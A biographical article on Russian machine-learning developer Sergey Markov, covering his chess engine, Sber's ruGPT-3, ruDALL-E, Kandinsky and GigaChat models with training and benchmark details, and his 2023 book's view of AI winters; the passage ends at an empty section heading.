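# Sergey Markov: language models at SberDevices and the book "Hunting Electric Sheep"

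## From chess programs to ruGPT-3: Markov's work up to 2021

Sergey Markov is a Russian machine-learning developer and populariser of science. In 2021 he headed the department of experimental machine-learning systems at SberDevices, a subsidiary of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, which now trades as Sber. SberDevices, which appears as SaluteDevices in papers from 2023 on, built Sber's voice assistants and smart devices. Markov's department had a leading part in developing ruGPT-3, a family of Russian language models that follows the design of OpenAI's GPT-3. He has since directed research on Sber's chatbot GigaChat, and in 2023 he published a popular history of artificial intelligence, *Охота на электроовец* ("Hunting Electric Sheep").

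### Chess and popular science

Markov's earliest public work is in computer chess, where the name is usually spelled Sergei Markoff. Markov wrote SmarThink, a chess engine, which is a program that chooses moves and relies on other software to display the board. Posts about it on programmers' forums run from September 2002 to January 2018, the last about version 1.98. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *SmarThink*, Markov wrote the engine in plain C, gave it a lot of chess knowledge to guide its search and drew on the ideas of Mikhail Botvinnik, the Soviet world champion who later worked on chess programs.

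One of Markov's techniques, the Botvinnik-Markoff extension, is widely known among chess programmers. It addresses the horizon problem, which arises because an engine looks only a limited number of moves ahead before scoring the position. The engine may play pointless moves that push a loss beyond that limit without preventing it. In October 2003 Markov proposed that an engine should search more deeply whenever the same threat comes back after a move that was supposed to answer it. The Chessprogramming wiki lists the technique in its entry on Markov, *Sergei S. Markoff*.

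According to the wiki, SmarThink won the Russian computer chess championship in 2004 and the Commonwealth of Independent States championship in 2005, and came third in the CIS championship in 2008. Its late versions owe much to automated tuning, in which software adjusts the numbers in an engine's scoring formula so that the programmer doesn't have to set them by judgement. This tuning is distantly related to the training described below, but on a much smaller scale.

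Markov also founded the popular-science site XX2 ВЕК ("22nd Century"), according to *Эпоха разумных систем* ("The Age of Intelligent Systems"), a 2025 interview in the Belarusian magazine Наука и инновации. Another interview, Serokell's *How Sber Built ruDALL-E*, mentions his post at SberDevices. Sberbank's later page *Machine Learning R&D Department* lists him as managing director of that department, whose fields include language, computer vision and speech synthesis.

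### Language models, pretraining and transformers

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. To write, software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

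Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage in making such a model. A training program has the model predict each next token in a very large body of text, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the right answer is always the next token. Developers can then adapt the model to a particular task by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning.

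Sberbank's own account of the project, *Sber has released the Russian-language model GPT-3 Large with 760 million parameters*, explains why continuing text is useful for so many tasks. In a dialogue, each reply continues the conversation so far, and in a list of questions and answers, each answer follows its question. A model that continues text well can therefore attempt both, often with only a few examples placed before the request.

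In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that made models of this size practical. Its central operation, attention, calculates for each token how much weight to give the other available tokens. The amount of text the network can process at once is called its context length. Dense attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the context length. Sparse attention makes only some of these comparisons, which saves computation but may reduce accuracy.

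### Why Sber wanted its own GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 drew wide attention in 2020 because it could translate, write verse and answer questions without separate training for each task. But about 93 per cent of its training text was in English. Sberbank said it began the project because only English speakers had been able to appreciate the model, an "annoying oversight" it meant to correct. Sber also had a practical interest, since its assistants already ran on several smaller transformers.

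Markov told Serokell that the wider aim was for a Russian team to take part in deep-learning research on equal terms with Facebook, DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. He linked this aim to open publication, saying that researchers reproduce one another's results, find errors and improve on the work, and that a group outside that cycle falls behind.

The obstacle was computing power. Sberbank estimated that a single Nvidia V100, a professional graphics processor (GPU), would need about six months to train the smallest GPT-3, with 125 million parameters, and almost 500 years to train the largest, with 175 billion. Renting the hardware for the largest would have cost more than a billion roubles. Sber owned Christofari, a supercomputer with 75 nodes of 16 V100s each, or 1,200 in all, but other projects were using part of it. The team settled on the lower end of OpenAI's range of sizes. The model that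 Sber called GPT-3 Large has 760 million parameters. It follows the design of the GPT-3 that had made the news but is about 230 times smaller.

### Who did what

Sber's management set aside computing time for the project, and several units shared the work. Markov's department led on the SberDevices side, with help from specialists in other teams. The other main partner was the AGI NLP team at Sberbank.AI, a separate research unit. The two groups assembled the text together, and the AGI NLP team did much of the cleaning, removed duplicates and prepared the validation and test sets. SberCloud, which maintained Christofari, set up the software environment needed to train across many GPUs.

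Markov's personal share is harder to establish. Sberbank credits units, not individuals. The notes published with the 760-million-parameter model, *rugpt3large_based_on_gpt2*, name only Dmitry Zmitrovich. Markov is listed tenth of thirteen authors on the later paper describing the models, *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023). The evidence is enough to say that Markov ran the department that led SberDevices' side of the project, but not to credit Markov with the design or the code.

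The first release, in 2020, accompanied a competition at AI Journey, Sber's annual AI conference. Entrants had to build something useful with ruGPT-3, and those in the junior section had to build a system that could write school-leaving essays. Sber published a medium model of about 350 million parameters and two versions of the large one, the first alternating sparse and dense attention and the second using only dense attention. In a surviving copy of the project's instructions, LostAlly's *ruGPT3Large, ruGPT3Medium and ruGPT2Large*, the developers recommend an older GPT-2 model as more stable and better tested. Another copy, *ru gpts*, also lists a small model and an XL one, both added later. Zmitrovich and colleagues describe three sizes, with 125, 355 and 760 million parameters, all under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

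### Training the 760-million-parameter model

Zmitrovich and colleagues put the ruGPT-3 corpus at 450 GB, drawn from Russian and English Wikipedia, news, books and filtered web pages. Sberbank had earlier described a first version of more than 600 GB, about 90% of it in Russian, which also included code from GitHub and Stack Overflow. The two descriptions may well refer to different training runs. In Sberbank's 2020 account, the team used Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which are tools for very large models, whereas the published 760-million-parameter model was made with the Transformers library.

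Next the team set the vocabulary at 50,000 tokens, using byte-level byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The network that processes these tokens has 24 layers.

Pretraining then ran in two stages. In the first, the model went through the data three times (three epochs) with a context of 1,024 tokens. In the second, it went through once more at 2,048 tokens, the same context as GPT-3. Short contexts take less compute, so it makes sense to do most of the training on them and lengthen the context at the end. Zmitrovich says the first stage took around 14 days on 128 GPUs (nearly five years of single-GPU time) and the second a few days on 16 GPUs.

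These figures agree with the 2023 paper, with two exceptions. Zmitrovich and colleagues give 16 days on 128 GPUs, which probably combines both stages. The discrepancy in the token count is more serious. According to the model's notes, it was trained "on 80B tokens for 3 epochs", while in the paper 80 billion is the total for all of pretraining. The arithmetic supports the notes. If 80 billion were the total for four passes, each pass would cover 20 billion tokens, and 450 GB of text would come to about 22 bytes per token. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, so the average token would be eleven letters long, longer than most Russian words. With 80 billion tokens in each pass, the average is about three letters, which is far more believable for a vocabulary of word fragments. The paper's figure could still be right if the team trained on only part of the corpus.

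Zmitrovich reports a final perplexity of 13.6 on the test set, a figure missing from the paper's description of the training. Perplexity measures how badly a text surprises a model. For a text of N tokens, one multiplies together the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came, takes the N-th root, and divides 1 by the result:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 13.6 corresponds to an average probability of about 7 per cent for the right token, against 1 in 50,000 for random guessing. Perplexity is only comparable between models that share a test text and a vocabulary,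 so this figure can't be used to rank ruGPT-3 against GPT-3.

### How well it did on tests

Zmitrovich and colleagues tested all thirteen models in their paper on standard Russian datasets. The other ten are transformers of different types, either encoders, which analyse text but do not write it, or encoder-decoders, which turn one text into another. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

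| Test | What it measures | ruGPT-3, 760M | Best of the thirteen | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian SuperGLUE | Average over nine language-understanding tasks | 50.5 | 75.2 | 81.1 |
| RuCoLA | Telling acceptable sentences from faulty ones (accuracy, %) | 56.8 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Inappropriate messages | Spotting messages on sensitive topics that could do harm (F1) | 64.4 | 82.9 | – |
| RuSimpleSentEval-2021 | Simplifying sentences (SARI, private test) | 39.4 | 43.4 | 66.1 |
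| Gazeta | Summarising news (ROUGE-L) | 19.7 | 23.0 | – |
| RUSSE Detoxification | Rewriting abusive text politely (joint score) | 50.8 | 58.5 | 49.0 |

The comparison in the first three rows favors ruGPT-3's rivals, because the researchers fine-tuned the other models for each task but not the large ruGPT-3. On Russian SuperGLUE, for example, they took whichever answer gave the whole text the lowest perplexity under ruGPT-3. The score on that test rose with model size, from 43.8 for the small model to 46.8 and then 50.5.

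For the three writing tasks, the team did fine-tune ruGPT-3, but it still scored below the best encoder-decoders on each. In summarising news, it scored higher than the smallest of them, ruT5-base (19.7 against 18.7). When the researchers read ruGPT-3's summaries, they found that the model tended to copy parts of the article. The scores deserve some suspicion, because returning the original sentence unchanged in the simplification test scores 43.9, more than any of the thirteen models, and ruGPT-3 outscores the human writers in the detoxification test. The researchers call for human judges.

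In January 2024 the organisers of MERA, a newer Russian benchmark, tested the 760-million-parameter model. MERA's *ruGPT-3-large* (2024) reports an overall score of 0.193, though the run left out some required tasks. On PARus, a choice between two alternatives, the model got 49.8 per cent right, no better than random guessing. It solved none of the programming problems, although Sberbank had presented the 2020 model as quite capable of writing code.

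### Safeguards around the early chatbot

Before ruGPT-3, SberDevices already had a chatbot that generated its own sentences. Joy, one of the characters in its assistant, used a GPT-2 model for small talk. The developers had trained the model on Russian literature and then on dialogues, and a ranking system picked the most interesting of its candidate replies. Sberbank acknowledged that such a chatbot could not be deployed without safeguards, and described two. The first was a set of rules, called microintents, that gave controlled answers to some of the most sensitive questions. The second was a separate model meant to deflect provocative questions.

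With fixed answers, the company knows exactly what the assistant will reply, can check the wording in advance and can change it in an afternoon without retraining anything. But a rule catches only the questions its author foresaw, so a user may get past it by rephrasing a question or approaching it over several turns. A separate model handles new wordings better because it learns from examples of provocations, but it will miss some and will also deflect harmless questions. ruGPT-3 scored poorly in the test on inappropriate messages, while specialised encoders did much better, which gives some support to using a separate system to detect provocations.

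Neither layer changes the model that writes the replies, so an innocent question that gets past both can still receive an offensive or false answer. Developers can instead train the model itself to avoid such answers, for instance by having people rate its answers and then training it to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3 in work published in 2022. Such training carries over to many questions that nobody foresaw, and it remains in effect wherever someone runs the model. It is also slower to correct and harder to verify, and determined users still find ways round it. Developers now commonly combine training with separate layers.

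The difference matters because anyone can download ruGPT-3 and build a product on it, and Joy's rules and second model protected only Joy's users. Zmitrovich and colleagues acknowledge that the training data contains stereotypes and tell developers to run their own safety evaluations before deployment. Markov similarly told Serokell that the image model ruDALL-E was a piece of technology, not a finished product, and that it can carry over prejudices from its data. He added that ethical tests were standard in the team's evaluations.

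### Into the Salute assistants

ruGPT-3 reached Sber's consumer products in November 2021. Salute, the company's assistant, has three characters, called Sber, Afina (Athena) and Joy, and runs in phone apps and on Sber's own devices, as Just AI's *Sber Salut* explains. At that month's AI Journey conference Sber announced that the 760-million-parameter ruGPT-3 now stood behind Joy and Athena, with separate training for each, while the character named Sber kept a different algorithm. The news article *Sber Switches Salute Voice Assistants to Russian GPT-3 Model* (2021) describes longer, continuous conversations by voice or text, on most topics a user might raise. Asked for a film, the assistant could first inquire whether the viewer would rather travel to the past or the future. Konstantin Kruglov, then chief executive of SberDevices, said that the company wanted people to see the assistants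 as partners in conversation and not as "soulless machines". At the same conference, ICT.Moscow (2021) reported, Sber showed a second use for ruGPT-3, a system built on it that writes program code.

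## Image models and GigaChat, 2021 to 2026

### ruDALL-E and Kandinsky

In 2021 OpenAI announced DALL-E, a transformer that generates pictures from written descriptions, but did not release the model. Sber built its own version, ruDALL-E, which takes descriptions in Russian. Markov told Serokell that much the same team had made ruGPT-3, and that most of the initial training code came from a branch of that project. Researchers from SberDevices, Sber AI, SberCloud, Samara University and the AI Research Institute (AIRI) contributed. They collected 120 million pairs of pictures and texts and trained two models, with 1.3 billion and 12 billion parameters. Training took 24,256 GPU-days, or about 66 years on a single GPU.

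A transformer can draw in much the same way that it writes, provided that another network first turns pictures into tokens. ruDALL-E uses an autoencoder for this, a network that learns to compress a picture into a small grid of codes and to rebuild the picture from them. Sber replaced OpenAI's autoencoder with its own, which did better on faces. Markov described three steps:

1. The tokenizer of the small ruGPT-3 splits the description into at most 128 tokens. The transformer continues this sequence with the codes of a picture, line by line, until it has filled a grid of 32 by 32, which takes 1,024 predictions. The autoencoder turns the grid into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels.
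2. The software repeats the process several times, varying how freely the model may choose among likely codes. A separate network, ruCLIP, scores how well each picture matches the description, and the software keeps the best one.
3. A last network enlarges the chosen picture to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

The second step exists because single attempts often failed. When asked for a cat with a red ribbon, an early version drew a cat with three ears. On book covers, the model drew shapes that looked like letters but didn't form words.

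Sber released the code and the trained models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Besides his general case for open research, Markov said the release was meant to encourage openness about models of this kind, since OpenAI had not published DALL-E in a form others could reproduce. He also had a practical example of the benefits of openness in a change that an outside programmer contributed in October 2021. It made generation up to ten times faster, and Sber adopted it for ruGPT-3 as well. Sber also had some commercial interest in the release, because companies that ran the free models on its cloud paid for the GPU time.

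The first ruDALL-E was named Malevich and the second Kandinsky, after the painters. Sber kept the name Kandinsky for the models that followed. By December 2025, Markov told Наука и инновации, the Kandinsky family could also generate video and three-dimensional objects, and a model called Malvina edited pictures on written instructions. He said Sber had been first with an editor that leaves the rest of the picture, such as people's faces, unchanged. Sber presented the newest version, Kandinsky 6.5, in November 2026. According to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a press release, it makes ten-second videos with sound and can combine people, objects and places from separate photographs.

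### The first GigaChat

Sberbank announced GigaChat on 24 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At first, only testers who joined a closed Telegram channel could use it (*Russia's Sberbank Launches Own Version of ChatGPT*, The Moscow Times, 2023). It ran on a set of networks that Sber called NeONKA. Its language model was ruGPT-3.5, with 13 billion parameters (www1.ru, 2023), and Kandinsky 2.1 generated the images. Russian Search News credits GigaChat to the SberDevices and Sber AI teams, with support from AIRI.

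Sber later released ruGPT-3.5 under the MIT licence. prog.world's *Sber opened access to the ruGPT-3.5 model* says the model was trained first on 300 GB of books, scientific articles and social-media text, then on 110 GB that included code, legal documents and Wikipedia. It has 17 times as many parameters as the large ruGPT-3 but the same context of 2,048 tokens. Size alone did little to improve its test results. It scored 0.213 on the Russian benchmark MERA, against 0.193 for the large ruGPT-3, although the two runs may not have covered the same tasks. Such a model becomes a usable chatbot largely through later training on dialogues.

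### Markov's titles and his part in the work

Markov still headed his department at SberDevices in late 2021. Prog.world's *GIGA R&D DAY*, a machine translation of notes from a SberDevices conference probably held in spring 2024, lists him as "GigaChat Research and R&D Program Manager". By December 2025 he was director for the development of AI technology at Sberbank itself, where, according to Наука и инновации, he led research on GigaChat, Kandinsky and the music model SymFormer.

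These posts made Markov responsible for research on GigaChat, but they don't show that he carried out the pretraining. At the 2024 conference, Valery Ternovsky and Alexander Kapitanov spoke about pretraining recipes, and Nikita Sidorov spoke about alignment, which means making a model do what its makers intend. Markov joined a panel on how Russian developers could catch up with Western competitors.

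The clearest evidence of Markov's role is *GigaChat Family* (2025), the GigaChat team's paper on the models' design and training. It lists eight people under pretraining, five for data and three for training, and names Fedor Minkin as supervisor. Markov is not listed as an author, but the acknowledgements thank "Sergey Markov and the R&D team" for feedback and contributions in the early stages. It seems fair to say that Markov helped start the work and later directed research around it, and to credit the team with the design and results described below. Markov told Наука и инновации that GigaChat was the collective product of many teams.

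### Pretraining from scratch

A company that wants a Russian chatbot can take an open model made elsewhere, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and train it further on Russian text. This is much cheaper than pretraining from scratch, but the company inherits the original vocabulary and can't choose most of the training data. Pretraining from scratch means starting with random parameters and choosing both the vocabulary and the data. The 2025 paper explains how the team did this for an open model with 20 billion parameters.

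The team began with the tokenizer and tried more than a hundred candidates on different mixtures of languages and code. The one with the best overall score averages 4.18 Russian characters per token, compared with 3.02 for Llama 3 and 2.04 for GPT-4. Llama 3 therefore needs about 38 per cent more tokens for the same Russian text, which makes it slower and uses up its context sooner.

The team gathered 4.4 trillion tokens of web text, 630 billion from books, articles and similar sources, 230 billion of program code and 9 billion of synthetic data, such as mathematical problems that a model had written and solved. They repeated the better material more often in training, making about 1.3 passes on average over the web text, two over the books and articles, and between five and six over the code. English makes up 64 per cent of the web text and Russian only 26 per cent, even though the paper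 describes the model as designed specifically for Russian. The first ruGPT-3 corpus had been almost entirely Russian.

As with ruGPT-3, pretraining started with short passages. The model processed 9.5 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192, and the team then lengthened the sequences to 32,000 and later 128,000 tokens. This extension took another 1.8 trillion tokens and tens of thousands of training steps. Later tests showed that a few thousand steps would have been enough.

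The team then fine-tuned the model on about 250,000 examples and, for the last of three released versions, added direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse, and adjusts the model to widen the gap between their probabilities. The gap can widen even when both answers become less likely. If the better answer falls from 10 per cent to 8 and the worse one from 10 to 1, the DPO objective improves, although the model is now less likely to give the better answer. The team blamed this effect for instability and invented facts, and changed the method to put more weight on raising the probability of the better answer.

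### Mixture of experts

In a dense transformer such as ruGPT-3, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Besides attention, each layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. A token then passes through the layer as follows:

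1. A small network called the router gives each expert a score for this token.
2. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the rest stay idle.
3. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and passes the sum to the next layer, which has its own router.

In the 20-billion-parameter model, the router selects from 64 experts, and two more experts process every token. Only the first layer has an ordinary feed-forward network.

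If a router selects a few experts too often early on, those experts get most of the training and improve, so the router selects them even more and the others learn almost nothing. The GigaChat team saw signs of this and used a penalty for uneven use to counter it. The experts came to specialise. When the researchers recorded which experts the router selected for different texts, the texts fell into groups such as sports, cooking, biology and programming. Raising the scores of the "sports" experts made the model write about sport.

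The saving in computation depends on the share of parameters that is active for each token. The open model uses 3 billion of its 20 billion parameters, or 15 per cent (16.5 per cent with the paper's more precise figure of 3.3 billion). The numbers for two later flagships come from the model cards published with them, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* and *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*. Those for GigaChat 4 come from Faisal (2026), *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*.

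| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open GigaChat | 20 billion | 3 billion | 15% |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | 702 billion | 36 billion | 5.1% |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 432 billion | 28 billion | 6.5% |
| GigaChat 4 | 708 billion | 41 billion | 5.8% |

GigaChat 3.1 Ultra has 54 times as many parameters as ruGPT-3.5 but activates less than three times as many for each token. In a speed test reported in *GigaChat-20B-A3B-base* by ai-sage, the name under which Sber publishes these models, the open model produced 137 tokens a second, compared with 135 for a dense Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 83 for Llama 3 8B.

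All the experts still have to be loaded into memory, because the router may pick any of them for the next token. According to Faisal, GigaChat 4 needs 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs even in its more compact format. Together, they have 1,280 GB of memory.

### Scores, from the 20-billion model to GigaChat 4

The open model's results are now history, but they show what Sber gained by training for Russian. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, with four options each, so guessing gives about 25 per cent. The project's page, *GigaChat*, compares the pretrained model with Llama and with Google's Gemma:

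| Model | MMLU, English (%) | MMLU, Russian (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 20B | 63.0 | 58.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2 | 54.1 | 11.1 |
| Gemma 9B | 70.6 | 62.6 | 8.0 |

GigaChat's performance dropped the least between English and Russian, and it overtook Llama in Russian. Gemma was still better in both languages, so GigaChat's training for Russian did not make up for Gemma's greater general ability. GigaChat was clearly weak at programming. Its chat version solved 33 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 solved 85 per cent.

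The larger models that Sber kept closed did better. GigaChat 2 Max scored 0.67 on MERA, close to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.682 and well below the human score of 0.852. But MERA is not an independent test of GigaChat. MERA's 2024 paper has twenty authors, of whom the first, Alena Fenogenova, coordinated the research for the GigaChat paper, and the last is Markov. In March 2026, outside examiners at Skoltech, a university in Moscow, gave GigaChat a 4, or "good", in a master's-level examination. Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026) reports that the model answered 76.9 per cent of 500 new questions correctly.

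Sber based the design of the third generation on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model, but trained the parameters from scratch on its own corpus, as ai-sage explains. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra departed further from DeepSeek V3 and uses linear attention instead of full attention in some layers. These layers update a fixed-size summary of the text with each token, so computation grows in proportion to the text's length rather than its square. The summary loses detail, so the other layers keep full attention. Markov had told Наука и инновации in December 2025 that a revised transformer block might well replace the classic one, but that no alternative had yet shown a radical advantage across a wide range of tasks.

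GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has 38 per cent fewer parameters than its predecessor, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, but it solved 42.6 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in software, compared with 8.6 per cent for the earlier model. It averaged 60.1 over fifteen tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. Its MERA score fell from 71.2 to 67.3. The "arena" scores on these model cards come from a judge comparing a model's answers with a rival's, so scores against different rivals are not directly comparable. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra has 82.1 on a Russian arena test on its own card and 38.3 on the later card, where the rival is GPT-5.

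Sber presented GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026 and released it under the MIT licence. It has a context of a million tokens, and about three quarters of its layers use linear attention. Sber's main claim is that the model can plan and carry out a long task by itself, over several hours and more than a hundred steps. Sber acknowledged that the world's leading models could already do this, as CNews reported in *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026). In Sber's comparison with five open models, GigaChat 4 came first in Russian dialogue, with 86 points to 82 for Qwen 3.5, and shared first place in general tasks.

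GigaChat 4's programming results are mixed. It scores 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but only 35.4 per cent on DeepSWE, which has longer software tasks, compared with 74.3 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Sber says the model is meant for long tasks, so the DeepSWE result probably matters more. Faisal also points out that Sber's comparison omits the strongest open models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8.

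### Safety training and safety tests

According to the 2025 paper, annotators judged the answers used for fine-tuning on safety, accuracy, and how well they followed instructions. The programming interface that customers use to access GigaChat has what the paper calls a "censorship filter" for inappropriate content. The paper doesn't specify what the filter blocks or how often it fails. Like Joy's safeguards, the filter doesn't cover people who download the open models.

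The only safety-related scores are from ruHHH, the part of MERA that checks whether a model can recognise the more honest, helpful or harmless answer. On harmlessness, GigaChat 2 Max scored 0.948, the same as people. The open chat model scored 0.759, and 0.793 after DPO. The harmlessness scores rise in steps of about 0.017, which suggests that the test has 58 questions and that the model got only two more right after DPO. The test measures only recognition, so a model that picks out the harmless answer may still write a harmful one when a user asks for it. The paper reports no attempts to provoke the models into harmful answers and no tests of dangerous abilities.

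The cards for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra and GigaChat 3.5 Ultra contain no information about safety training or safety tests. Under the heading "Alignment", the card for 3.5 lists fine-tuning, DPO and a new stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores given to its own answers. But the benefits it reports from the new stage are better instruction-following and higher arena scores.

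At the conference where Sber launched GigaChat 4, a Russian council on AI in software development presented a manifesto on working with AI agents. Under the manifesto, as ITWeb summarises it, a person sets the goal, grants permissions, accepts the result and can stop the agent. The rules apply to the people and companies that sign it, and they don't indicate how reliably GigaChat 4 stays within its permissions during a task lasting several hours.

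### Computing power and export controls

Markov sees three strengths in Russian AI: the country's mathematical tradition, its experience of large engineering projects and, at Sber in particular, a big business that wants to use the results. He thinks developers compete less to find the best architecture than to build an organisation that can keep producing good models. He wants Sber to become a "machine of innovations" that doesn't depend on a few talented individuals.

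Its main constraint is computing power. Markov told Наука и инновации that the shortage was worldwide and linked it to the concentration of the electronics industry in a few hands. It was especially pressing, he said, because Western countries were tightening export controls. He said Sber had managed to adapt, but he gave no figures for the hardware it had or lacked.

The controls have not prevented Sber from training models with more than 700 billion parameters, but it is harder to tell whether they delayed or weakened those models. Mixture of experts and linear attention both suit a company short of GPUs, but developers with easier access to chips use them too. Sber plainly depends on American hardware, since it states the requirements for running GigaChat 4 in H100s, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to Russia. Sber is also under US blocking sanctions, and Faisal advises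 anyone in the United States to check the rules before downloading the model.

Markov hopes that a change in hardware will give Russia a better position. He believes that conventional electronics is near the end of its development and that quite different computing devices may replace it in 10 to 20 years.

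## The book of 2023 and its history of artificial intelligence

Markov's *Охота на электроовец* ("Hunting Electric Sheep"), published in 2023, is a history of artificial intelligence for general readers that also discusses AI risk and alignment. The title alludes to Philip K. Dick's 1968 novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, whose hero hunts escaped androids and keeps an electric sheep.

Markov's main historical claim in his December 2025 interview with Наука и инновации is that the "winters" of AI, when the field supposedly stagnated, have been exaggerated. The interview doesn't mention the book, so it is evidence of what he thought two years later and not necessarily of what the book argues.

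### What counts as a winter

Histories of AI usually alternate between booms and slumps. Storozhuk (2021), in *Искусственный интеллект* ("Artificial Intelligence"), divides the history into a first spring, a second spring and a winter of stagnation. Many writers treat the 1970s as the classic winter. Markov told Наука и инновации that he regards this scheme with some irony, because researchers were often very active in the years others call failures.

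Whether he is right depends partly on the definition of "AI winter", which has changed. Zaikova (2023), in *Ноябрь искусственного интеллекта* ("The November of Artificial Intelligence"), traces the term to an analogy with nuclear winter. It first described a chain reaction in which experts' pessimistic forecasts led to a sharp reduction in AI research. Later, influenced by the idea of a "hype cycle", it came to mean the downswing in an investment cycle. The phrase "nuclear winter" dates only from 1983, so nobody in the 1970s could have used the comparison.

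Lively research in the 1970s is direct evidence against an AI winter in the original sense of the term. It is much weaker evidence against one in the later sense, because investors can leave a field while the remaining researchers do excellent work. Markov's evidence is about research, but he accepts that AI received less attention than before and that the period can be called a winter to the extent that society had turned to other things.

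### The cuts of the 1970s

Money almost certainly became scarcer. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a report on AI by the mathematician James Lighthill, who found that the field had fallen well short of its promises. One of his main objections was the "combinatorial explosion". A program choosing among ten actions at each step faces 100 possible sequences after two steps and 10 billion after ten, so a method that works on a small demonstration may be useless on a real problem.

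According to Mikhailov (2011) in *"Искусственный интеллект" как аргумент в споре о мышлении* ("'Artificial Intelligence' as an Argument in the Debate about Thinking"), slides for a philosophy seminar, Britain and the United States began cutting funding for AI projects with no definite practical purpose in about 1974, after the expected results failed to arrive.

Two of Markov's examples, reading printed characters and recognising speech, had an obvious "practical purpose", so they were less exposed to cuts of this kind than research on general reasoning or general-purpose robots. Lighthill also criticised attempts to build general robots more harshly than automation for specific tasks. Progress in character recognition is therefore compatible with a severe winter elsewhere in AI.

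### Markov's examples

Markov first mentions convolutional neural networks, which later became central to image recognition. A convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position in a picture. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a unit connected to every pixel needs 10,000 parameters, while a detector that covers a 5 by 5 patch needs 25. Once the detector has learned to find an edge or a corner in one place, it can find the same feature anywhere else in the picture.

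The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima built an early network of this type, the neocognitron. It alternated two kinds of layer. Cells in the first kind detected a feature at a particular position, and cells in the second responded if the feature appeared anywhere in a small neighbourhood. After several such pairs of layers, the network could recognise a character even if it was shifted or slightly distorted.

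Fukushima described the neocognitron in Japanese in 1979 and in English in 1980, so Markov's date is just barely correct. The example is weaker as evidence about the AI winter, because Fukushima worked in the laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, which did not depend on British or American research budgets. It shows that important work continued elsewhere, but not that the cuts did little harm in Britain and the United States.

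Markov's second example is the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California and its MINOS programme. MINOS was a series of machines that learned to classify patterns, including hand-printed characters, by adjusting their connections. SRI developed them mainly in the 1960s, before the cuts. This is consistent with Markov's account, in which the SRI team of the 1970s was building on what MINOS had achieved and modern text-recognition systems are largely its heirs. But MINOS itself isn't evidence that the 1970s were productive.

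The SRI work that followed is better evidence. Markov says SRI had leading results for the time in speech recognition, understanding dialogue and controlling robots. But its speech research was part of a programme that the US defence research agency, now called DARPA, funded from 1971 to 1976 and then chose not to continue. SRI's best-known robot, Shakey, dates from 1966 to 1972. Governments had therefore paid for a good part of the work Markov cites as evidence against the AI winter before they withdrew their support.

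He also says that much neural-network research has its roots in this period. That is true of Fukushima's work, but SRI's later projects fit the claim less well. Some of the same people still worked at SRI, but it had largely moved away from learning machines like MINOS by the time of Shakey, which planned its actions mostly with explicit symbols and logical rules.

### Money and research

Funding cuts usually take years to affect research, because grants run for several years, students finish their degrees and laboratories keep the equipment they have already bought. Results published in 1975 may reflect decisions made in 1970, and the damage from a cut in 1974 may only become apparent around 1980, in the form of projects that nobody started. A list of successes doesn't include those projects, so a historian would need yearly counts of researchers, doctorates and grants for each country to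 measure the decline in research.

Markov's argument also benefits from hindsight. Convolutional networks look like a great achievement of the 1970s because faster processors and much larger collections of pictures made them so effective in the 2010s. When Fukushima designed his network, few people outside a small community had reason to think it mattered more than dozens of other designs. A researcher looking for a job in 1975 could reasonably have called the period a winter, even if a historian can now find the beginnings of deep learning in it.

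Still, Markov's point is a useful correction to histories that skip from one boom to the next, and it applies beyond the decade he discusses. Mikhailov describes a revival in the 1980s, when expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) were a commercial success, followed by ups and downs through the 1990s. Many accounts place a second winter around the end of the 1980s. Yet in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes, using the method of adjusting parameters that developers still use today. A large company supported this research while the market for expert systems was collapsing.

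The most defensible version of the thesis is therefore that funding and public interest fell sharply in some countries and for some kinds of AI, while research continued in others and produced results that proved very important. This is a narrower claim than denying that AI winters happened.

### Old ideas and new breakthroughs

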